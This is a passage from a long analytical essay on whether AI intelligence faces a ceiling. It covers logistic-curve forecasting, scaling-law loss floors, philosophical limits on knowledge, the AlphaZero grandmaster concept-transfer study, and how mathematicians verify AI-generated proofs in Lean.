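When A is 1, distinguishing the lowest ceiling from the highest requires measuring the growth rate to better than one per cent. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's estimates of how fast its time horizon doubles differ by nearly half, depending on the year the calculation starts from.

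A slowdown becomes easy to see only shortly before the curve's midpoint. When A reaches a tenth of the ceiling, growth is 10 per cent below the exponential rate, and the midpoint is only about three of the original doubling times away. For a measure that had been doubling every four months, that is about a year. This interval is the same for any ceiling, so raising the ceiling ten-thousandfold only delays both the slowdown and the midpoint, in this case by about four and a half years.

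The physicist Theodore Modis has fitted logistic curves to technologies and social trends for decades. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he claims that exponential growth which has begun to transform society will increase by only about another order of magnitude. He first compares an S-curve with the exponential it resembles early on. If the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a proportion p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling this gap is 15 per cent, which Modis thinks most readers would notice. The ceiling is then about seven times the present level.

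This calculation is correct for a process that has just fallen 15 per cent below its exponential. If the process hasn't visibly fallen behind, the ceiling must be more than about seven times the current level, and it could be a million times that level. To rule out such a high ceiling, Modis adds that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches a tenth of its final size, just as a small tree seedling can still be eaten by rabbits. But a thing's effect depends on its absolute size as well as on the fraction reached. A redwood that will eventually grow to 100 metres is already taller at 10 metres than most full-grown apple trees.

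His method has had some success. He fitted a curve to data up to 1988 and concluded that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the United States, when others were predicting catastrophe. Figures for the following decade stayed close to the curve. But he expected the epidemic's growth to be almost complete by 1994, so his data probably already included much of the slowdown.

His forecasts for computing were too low. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by at most another factor of eight. Intel's largest processor in 2012 had about 3.1 billion, which implies a ceiling of 25 billion, but by 2022 Apple was selling a processor with 114 billion. That processor joins two chips, but each chip has more than twice as many transistors as the ceiling allows.

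Modis also wrote that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. According to World Bank figures, the share was roughly nine in ten in both by 2024. Modis did expect a new S-curve to begin after a lull of about ten years. That makes his forecast more reasonable, but it also means the ceiling he calculated applied only to one wave of growth.

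World population shows how much an estimated ceiling depends on the data. Modis's curve for 1900 to 2009 flattens during this century. He also fits the same equation to the last 2,000 years, using data points too far apart to show the recent slowdown. That curve approaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700. He puts the uncertainty in the ceiling at up to 75 per cent either way. The true uncertainty may be larger, because he also says that the curve is 23 per cent complete, while the population of 6 billion in 2000 was only about a third of one per cent of the ceiling.

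Modis applied the same approach to 28 milestones in cosmic and human history, from the Big Bang to the internet. If the change brought by each milestone grows exponentially, the gaps between them shrink so fast that infinite change should have happened by about 2023. A logistic fit instead puts the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. He acknowledged that the quality of the fits gave only weak grounds for choosing between them. The exponential prediction has clearly failed, but that isn't much evidence for the 2033 date, and historians could disagree about whether the AI systems of the 2020s count as a milestone.

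His remaining argument is that people will stop wanting more computing power, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. He therefore expects computing to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 operations a second that Kurzweil envisaged. That would still allow up to 10^25 operations a second, ten billion times Carlsmith's figure for the human brain.

### The floor under text prediction

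A different kind of asymptote appears in the equations that AI companies use to plan their models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

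L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. As N and D grow, the last two terms approach zero, and the loss approaches a horizontal asymptote at 1.69, called the irreducible loss. At that level, predicting each token is as hard on average as guessing among 5.4 equally likely options.

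The researchers' main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. For a model with a thousand times as many parameters, trained on a thousand times as much text, the formula gives a loss of 1.72. This small difference can make it look as if language models were already close to their limit in 2022.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data behind this estimate from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit puts the irreducible loss at 1.82. The two estimates differ by about half the apparent gap between Chinchilla's loss and the original floor. Both apply only to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens.

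The floor on a model's loss depends on the text, not on the reader's ability. However intelligent a reader is, they can't predict the digits after "my phone number is" unless they already know the number. A model that reached the floor would use everything the preceding words reveal about the next one. For some texts, that would take extraordinary ability. If a page gives a very large number and then its prime factors, predicting the factors reliably requires knowing how to factorise the number.

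An average also hides the cases that matter most. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model assigns the right answer a probability of only one in a thousand. Learning to solve all those problems would reduce its average loss by about 0.0007, too little to notice among the other tokens. A model could therefore be very close to the floor and still lack most of the useful abilities it could gain.

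Developers have also stopped relying on text prediction alone. They now train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, and let them reason for longer before answering. The irreducible loss doesn't limit either method. Genewein and colleagues think models could also learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world, so the supply of human text would limit them less.

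### Why evolution may have stopped early

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers accepted that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but saw little reason to think that people are close to the limit. He thought it would be surprising if a technological species that evolved only recently were already near the maximum. Thorstad, who counts Chalmers among the main defenders of the singularity hypothesis, bases his own objection mostly on diminishing returns, which could occur even if the ceiling were far above human ability.

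A reader commenting on Howey's second essay suggests that evolution might have stopped early because intelligence places heavy demands on the body. On this view, there is no reason to expect people to be much more intelligent than the minimum needed for a technological civilisation. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. A larger brain would need more food and make childbirth more dangerous. Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the disadvantages outweigh the benefits to survival and reproduction, which can happen long before extra intelligence stops being useful for science.

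Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* asks whether thermodynamics limits any intelligence made of neurons, and whether the human brain is already near that limit. It may be, because smaller neurons fire more often by accident, while larger ones take up more room and use more energy. But a limit on neurons would not apply to computers.

Chalmers's argument works well against a ceiling that lies near human ability by chance. It is weaker if something would cause the ceiling to be there. One such cause is that today's AI learns much of what it knows from people's writing. A system that only imitated experts might stop improving at about their level. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit in Go by learning entirely from games against itself, but the rules of Go gave it a reliable check on who had won. Where no such check exists, as in much of philosophy or politics,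 a ceiling near the best human work remains plausible.

### More than one way to be ahead

Even if no machine ever has better ideas than the best people, machines can be faster, easier to copy and better at remembering. At a hundred times human speed, ten years of thinking takes about five weeks, though experiments take as long as before. Every new surgeon needs well over a decade of training, but a company that has trained one AI system can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers. A person can hold only about four items in mind at once, whereas some current models can take in several long books.

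Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly these advantages could grow. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, a company could run ten billion copies of an AI system for each one it runs today, more than the number of people alive. If investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year, so work costing a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars after ten years. Genewein and colleagues call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it wouldn't require the best systems to improve.

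But copies can't always make up for a lack of ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Extra workers help far more with work that divides into many separate pieces, such as testing drug candidates, than with a problem that needs one unusual insight.

Each copy could also use its computing power more efficiently. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10^13. It assumes that a brain performs 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and compares this with a training run of 10^29 operations. If each operation is equally useful, matching the brain would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100,000. Forethought gets the rest from improvements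 on the brain, which it doesn't regard as the limit, partly because people could learn from much better data. This comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain, and an AI developer may need computing power to reproduce some of what evolution did.

If software improved threefold a year, a factor of 10^13 would last about 27 years. How much more capable AI would become in that time depends on how intelligence scales with computing power. *the three ai pills* assumes that intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing power. Exponential growth in computing then gives roughly linear growth in intelligence, which the essay says doesn't look like a process with an asymptote. That holds only while computing power keeps growing, because its logarithm stops rising once it reaches a physical limit. On the same assumption, a 10^13 gain would amount to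 13 equal steps in intelligence, one for each tenfold increase. If ability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, the same gain would make AI ten trillion times as capable. Forethought's estimate is therefore good evidence that the limits on efficiency are distant, but we can't use it to calculate how far above human ability a ceiling would lie.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

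If a ceiling is near, newer models should stop scoring higher on new tests, even when scores are still well below the maximum. Companies with different designs should get stuck at about the same level, while their systems continue to get cheaper and faster. If the ceiling is distant, scores on each hard new test should rise toward the maximum, as they did on earlier tests, and when one method stops working, another should replace it. AI should also start to solve problems that many able people have worked on for years.

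Fixed tests are poorly suited to measuring how far above human ability a ceiling lies, because systems can reach the maximum score. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, propose generating planning problems of steadily increasing difficulty, recording the hardest level at which a system succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time, and tracking how that level changes. They report no figures for named models, so the proposal is untested, but it avoids a maximum score as long as someone can keep generating harder problems and checking the answers.

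With such a measure, forecasters could check whether the proportional growth rate falls in a straight line as capability rises, as it does on a logistic curve. Suppose the measure grows at 100 per cent a year when it stands at 10, and at 90 per cent when it stands at 20. A straight line through those points reaches zero growth at 110, so that is the ceiling. But if the second growth rate is really 95 per cent, the ceiling is 210, and if it is 85 per cent, the ceiling is about 77. If it is still 100 per cent, there is no sign of a ceiling. An estimate from only a few years of data will therefore be very rough, and it assumes that the curve is logistic.

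Both sides could also be right, if AI kept improving in fields where computers can check the answers and levelled off in the others. An average over many benchmarks would hide this, particularly if most of them have answers that are easy to mark.

A slowdown alone wouldn't show that AI is near a ceiling, because a fall in investment or a shortage of chips would also slow progress. The evidence would be stronger if several companies increased their effective compute a thousandfold and their AI still couldn't solve harder problems. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that test would take about three years.

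## What would a limit mean for what humans and machines can know?

Intelligence and knowledge can have different limits. A perfect reasoner that sees only the back of a playing card can't tell which card it is, because it doesn't have enough information. Even AIXI, which has the highest possible score for intelligence, starts without knowing which environment it is in.

Suppose exactly one of a million compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no result. Someone who tests the compounds one by one needs about 500,000 experiments on average. A more intelligent researcher could find the compound in 20 by designing experiments that each halve the number of candidates (2^20 is just over a million). Halving is the most that a yes-or-no experiment can be guaranteed to do, so no amount of intelligence can guarantee finding the compound in fewer than 20.

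### What reasoning can't replace

Experiments also take time. If each of the 20 takes a week, doing them in sequence takes 20 weeks. An experimenter could instead number the compounds in binary, prepare one mixture for each binary digit, and test all 20 mixtures at once. That would give the answer in a week, but no method could give it sooner. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however fast the researchers think. A simulation can sometimes replace an experiment, but only if the people or machines that build it already know the relevant laws and starting conditions.

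Some data are lost for good. Aeschylus wrote at least 70 plays, and only seven survive under his name. If today's world would be exactly the same whichever of two versions of a lost play he wrote, no mind can work out which it was, though it might judge which is more likely. But it is hard to know which losses are final. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum to charcoal, and since 2023 researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read parts of scrolls that nobody could unroll. The expansion of the universe causes a more certain loss, because the light that the most distant visible galaxies emit today will never reach us.

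In a chaotic system, such as the market that Hamacher modelled, more precise measurements extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about 40 days.

Forty days is the most that a forecaster could expect, because the smallest errors often grow fastest. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on weather forecasts. In the simplest theory of turbulence, each time a forecaster halves the size of the smallest eddies they can observe, the forecast gets longer by only about 63 per cent as much as it did the time before. If the first halving adds two days, the total gain is

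2 + 1.26 + 0.79 + 0.50 + ... = about 5.4 days

Forecast length then has a horizontal asymptote, even if measurements keep improving indefinitely. This limit applies equally to people and machines, unlike the one Vinge described, where one mind can't anticipate a better one. It limits prediction, but not necessarily control. For example, a farmer with a reservoir can water crops without knowing whether it will rain in six weeks.

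### Does inquiry have an end?

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, thought that inquiry approaches a limit. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he defined the truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is "fated" to agree on eventually. One of his examples was the speed of light, which investigators can calculate from eclipses of Jupiter's moons or small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, or measure in a laboratory. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each method improves.

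Peirce accepted that human stubbornness could postpone this agreement for as long as our species lasts. If another species then took up the investigation, he wrote, it would eventually have to reach the same true opinion. On his view, machines that investigate for long enough should end up agreeing with people, even if they think very differently.

Peirce also considered facts lost to history. He replied that we have no right to assume that a clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough. This reply is weak when the evidence no longer exists, because further investigation can't restore it. In later writings, he treated convergence more as a hope that inquirers need than as something they can count on.

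In an 1879 note on the economy of research, Peirce also argued that additions to knowledge require more and more resources as an investigation continues, while each is worth less. To halve the random error in an average, for example, an astronomer needs four times as many observations.

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh who wrote extensively on Peirce, accepted that science faces rising costs but not that it approaches a final state. In *The Limits of Science* (1984), he argued that science can never be finished, because each answer raises questions that nobody could have asked before. For example, nobody could ask why the electron has its particular charge until someone had discovered electrons. Rescher also thought that later theories often overturn earlier ones instead of making them more precise.

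The history of the speed of light supports both philosophers. Measurements of the speed converged so closely that in 1983 an international conference used it to define the metre, which fixed its value. Physicists' explanation of light, however, kept changing, from waves in an invisible medium to electromagnetic fields to photons.

In *Epistemetrics* (2006), Rescher proposed that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information:

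K = log I

In the formula K = log I, I is the amount of information and K is the amount of real knowledge people can extract from it. In base 10, a million items give 6 units of knowledge and a billion give 9, so a thousand times more information gives only 50% more knowledge. If information grows exponentially, knowledge therefore grows only at a steady rate, though with no ceiling. The formula is better read as a summary of Rescher's view than as a measured law, since it depends on how one counts knowledge, just as the shape of progress in chess depended on the choice of scale.

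Rescher doubted that anyone could name a particular question that science will never answer, because that would require knowing what future science can do. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within 30 years, astronomers were using starlight to identify elements in stars.

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic than either. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can do anything that the laws of nature don't forbid, if they have the right knowledge. He reasons that if a task were impossible no matter what anyone knew, the impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and so a consequence of its laws. He expects every solution to create new problems, as Rescher did, but thinks that people can solve those too, so explanations can keep improving without bound. His argument is compatible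 with the limits described above. The laws of physics may forbid the recovery of a lost play or a perfect forecast of the weather, and Deutsch's principle includes no estimate of how long it takes to acquire the right knowledge.

### Could machines understand things that people can't?

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. He reasons from the universality of computers, which means that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can. He thinks the human brain is universal in a similar way, and that believing in explanations people could never grasp, even with the help of computers, is believing in the supernatural. In his view, machines can exceed us only in speed and memory, and technology can make up for both.

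The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of it. A monkey can understand things closed to a rat, and people can understand things closed to a monkey. McGinn sees no reason why other minds couldn't understand things closed to people.

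McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can never form the concept of that property. We have access to consciousness through introspection and to the brain through the senses, but neither gives us access to both. Scientists often infer things that nobody can perceive, such as electromagnetic fields, but McGinn argues that inference from physical observations leads only to more physical concepts. A mind with different faculties might find the answer easy.

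McGinn's argument avoids part of Rescher's objection, because it is about human faculties rather than the future of science. But it relies heavily on the claim that no inference could bridge the two kinds of evidence. People who had never heard of electromagnetic fields might have been just as confident about the limits of inference.

Deutsch's argument also has a gap. In principle, a person could carry out any computer program with pencil and paper, including an AI. At ten seconds per operation, reproducing one second of work by the Nvidia B200 chip would take more than 600 million years. Deutsch would count that as a difference in speed, but even someone who finished the calculation might not understand it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules for handling the symbols. He carries out the program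 correctly without knowing what his answers mean.

Deutsch can reply that understanding is a program, which a brain with enough memory could run. That may be true, but a universal computer doesn't make every program on it equally capable. A weak chess engine still plays badly on a laptop that could run the strongest one. If the brain is universal, human tissue could support a better mind, perhaps after drastic alteration, but a person might still be unable to learn everything that mind would know.

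The recent record in mathematics suggests that machines differ from people in speed and persistence more than in kind. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used existing mathematical tools that apparently hadn't been applied to this problem before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that believing the conjecture was true had probably held people back. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, so people could clearly understand this result.

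One success can't refute McGinn, because he claims only that some questions are beyond human understanding. A better test is to give people more time and better teaching. If their understanding of a machine's idea keeps improving, however slowly, the obstacle is probably speed or memory. If they still understand none of it after decades of good teaching, that would be evidence for McGinn, though someone who agrees with Deutsch could always argue that people need more time.

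### How wide could the gap become?

Suppose, as Peirce might have, that all inquiry approaches the same complete body of knowledge. Call it 100 units, and let people and machines both start at 20. People halve the distance that remains every 50 years, and machines every 5. After t years,

people: 100 − 80 × 2^(−t/50)

machines: 100 − 80 × 2^(−t/5)

The first three columns of figures below follow these formulas. The fourth assumes that some knowledge is closed to people, as McGinn believes, so they halve their distance to a ceiling of 60 instead. The last column has no ceiling, and knowledge grows with the logarithm of information, as Rescher proposed. The information available to people doubles every 50 years and that available to machines every 5, and each doubling adds 10 units of knowledge.

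| Year | People | Machines | Gap with a shared ceiling | Gap with a ceiling of 60 for people | Gap with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 55 | 18 |
| 25 | 43 | 97.5 | 54 | 66 | 45 |
| 50 | 60 | 99.9 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| 100 | 80 | nearly 100 | 20 | 50 | 180 |
| 200 | 95 | nearly 100 | 5 | 42.5 | 360 |

With a shared ceiling, the gap peaks at about 56 around year 18 and then slowly closes. It stays above 40 for more than four decades, so someone could spend most of their adult life far behind the machines even though both are approaching the same ceiling. With separate ceilings, the gap never falls below 40, and without a ceiling it keeps growing. The gap widens for the first 18 years in all three cases, so we can't tell which case applies just from seeing it widen.

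These figures assume that people learn nothing from machines. If people also closed 5 per cent of the gap each year by learning from them, the gap with a shared ceiling would be about 23 at year 25 and about 5 at year 50. How fast people learn from machines can therefore matter more to them than how fast they make discoveries themselves. With a separate ceiling of 60, learning from machines would get people to that level sooner but never beyond it.

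### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers one of the few direct tests of such transfer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without seeing any human play, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it developed many of the concepts that people use. Peirce would expect roughly this of two investigators who study the same thing by different methods. The finding leaves open whether AlphaZero also knew things that people didn't, and whether people could learn them.

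Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first looked for signs that AlphaZero had knowledge beyond that of human players. They ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's neural network and counted the independent patterns of activity each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857. The researchers treated this difference as only a rough indication that AlphaZero's games might contain new concepts.

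They then extracted individual concepts. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers compared the network's activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along the ones it rejected. They searched for the simplest pattern that was at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected ones at every step, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept. To illustrate a concept, they made puzzles from other positions where the same pattern separated good plans from inferior ones.

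Most candidates were useless for teaching or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles for each concept and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the patterns in human games and from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns matched it better, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

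Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
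| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move for a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the enemy king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the grandmaster had not combined them.

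The study is encouraging but small. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the improvement might come partly from a general lesson to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players would be less prone to it. Their estimate of the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, also seems too precise. They report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, it should be at least 0.3, because the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even with that larger error, the gain would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

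*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes this knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is a fair description of the concepts the grandmasters learned, but it can't be extended to everything AlphaZero has learned. The researchers selected concepts that a student could pick up from a few examples, so they probably filtered out any that humans can't understand before a grandmaster saw them.

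The grandmasters also learned by example, without an explanation in words. The researchers described some of the concepts in writing but warned that the descriptions might be incomplete. A player can therefore learn to find a machine's moves without being able to say what makes them good.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

Mathematicians faced a much larger transfer on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, from a model it had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Nearly all came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results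 from unreleased frontier AI model*.

If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. This would also help anyone looking for a limit, because without the failures outsiders can't tell whether the model gets stuck on problems of a particular kind or runs out of time.

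OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error was in a central argument of one manuscript and in a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors that may be serious.

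About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. People have to check the rest, and the volume makes that slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

Even specialists can find the manuscripts difficult to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague couldn't understand the one about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. People had helped to prepare the manuscripts in OpenAI's smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Producing results became much easier between the two releases,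 but explaining them did not. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases.

### Knowing that a theorem is true

Proofs can now be too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, reading it would take about 24 years. Lean's checker accepted the proof, and the next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in it.

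Lean relies on a small part of the program, the kernel, to check that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. People still have to check that the code states the right theorem, but this is far easier than reading the proof, because the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state with the definitions in Lean's shared library.

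A computer-checked proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September as a paper with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed in October that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studied only the paper could therefore understand its unverified argument but trust the result because of a different proof in the code, which nobody has explained.

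Does anyone know that the Riemann hypothesis is true? Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified, but writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't count himself as knowing a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself, which is a very strict standard. The original proof of a central theorem in algebra, the classification of finite simple groups, ran to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and most mathematicians who use the theorem have read very little of the proof. They know it is true in the ordinary way that people know things from reliable experts. But at least one author understood each part of that proof, while possibly nobody understands most of the 17 million lines.

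In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge's code isn't a proof. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a theorem is true, but changing the definition doesn't make the theorem any less certain. If the code is sound, every result that depends on the Riemann hypothesis is now safe to use, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

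Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem long before AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the referees couldn't certify all of it after years of work. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade putting it in a form a computer could check. Hales had understood his argument from the beginning, and the computer check later made other people certain of it, which is the reverse of the order in the Riemann hypothesis case.

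The mathematician Bill Thurston held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, and Bessis (2026) uses this remark as his motto in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Understanding also has practical uses. Someone who knows why a theorem holds can often tell which of its assumptions are necessary, adapt the method to another problem, or notice when a mistake has led to an implausible conclusion. The mathematician Terence Tao said in an October 2026 lecture that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone now harms mathematics, because solving problems is only a means to other ends.

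This could make people who can explain machine results more valuable. The economist Filipe Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that knowledge has little use if people can't understand it well enough to apply it. His evidence is an experiment with readers of a German newspaper, in which those asked to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones then trusted the paper less but visited it more. The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but it assumes that people will remain the best interpreters. If AI learns to explain proofs as well as it finds them, mathematicians will benefit from reading the explanations but may lose the work of writing them.

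Some proofs may have no readable explanation. If a computer could calculate, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could settle the halting problem by searching every proof up to that limit. No computer can settle the halting problem, so no computer can calculate such a limit, and some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. This follows from the same mathematics as incompleteness and applies to machines as well as people, though a machine can read much longer proofs. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof that would fit in a book.

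People can therefore catch up with machines in knowing what is true while falling further behind in understanding why. They can catch up on what is true as quickly as they can run a trusted checker. To find out whether a machine's proof also improves their understanding, mathematicians could use Schut and colleagues' method with the grandmasters. They would try a set of related problems without help, study the proof with the best available explanation, and then try new problems. If they solved more of the new problems, they would have learned something from the proof that Lean's verdict alone could not have taught them.
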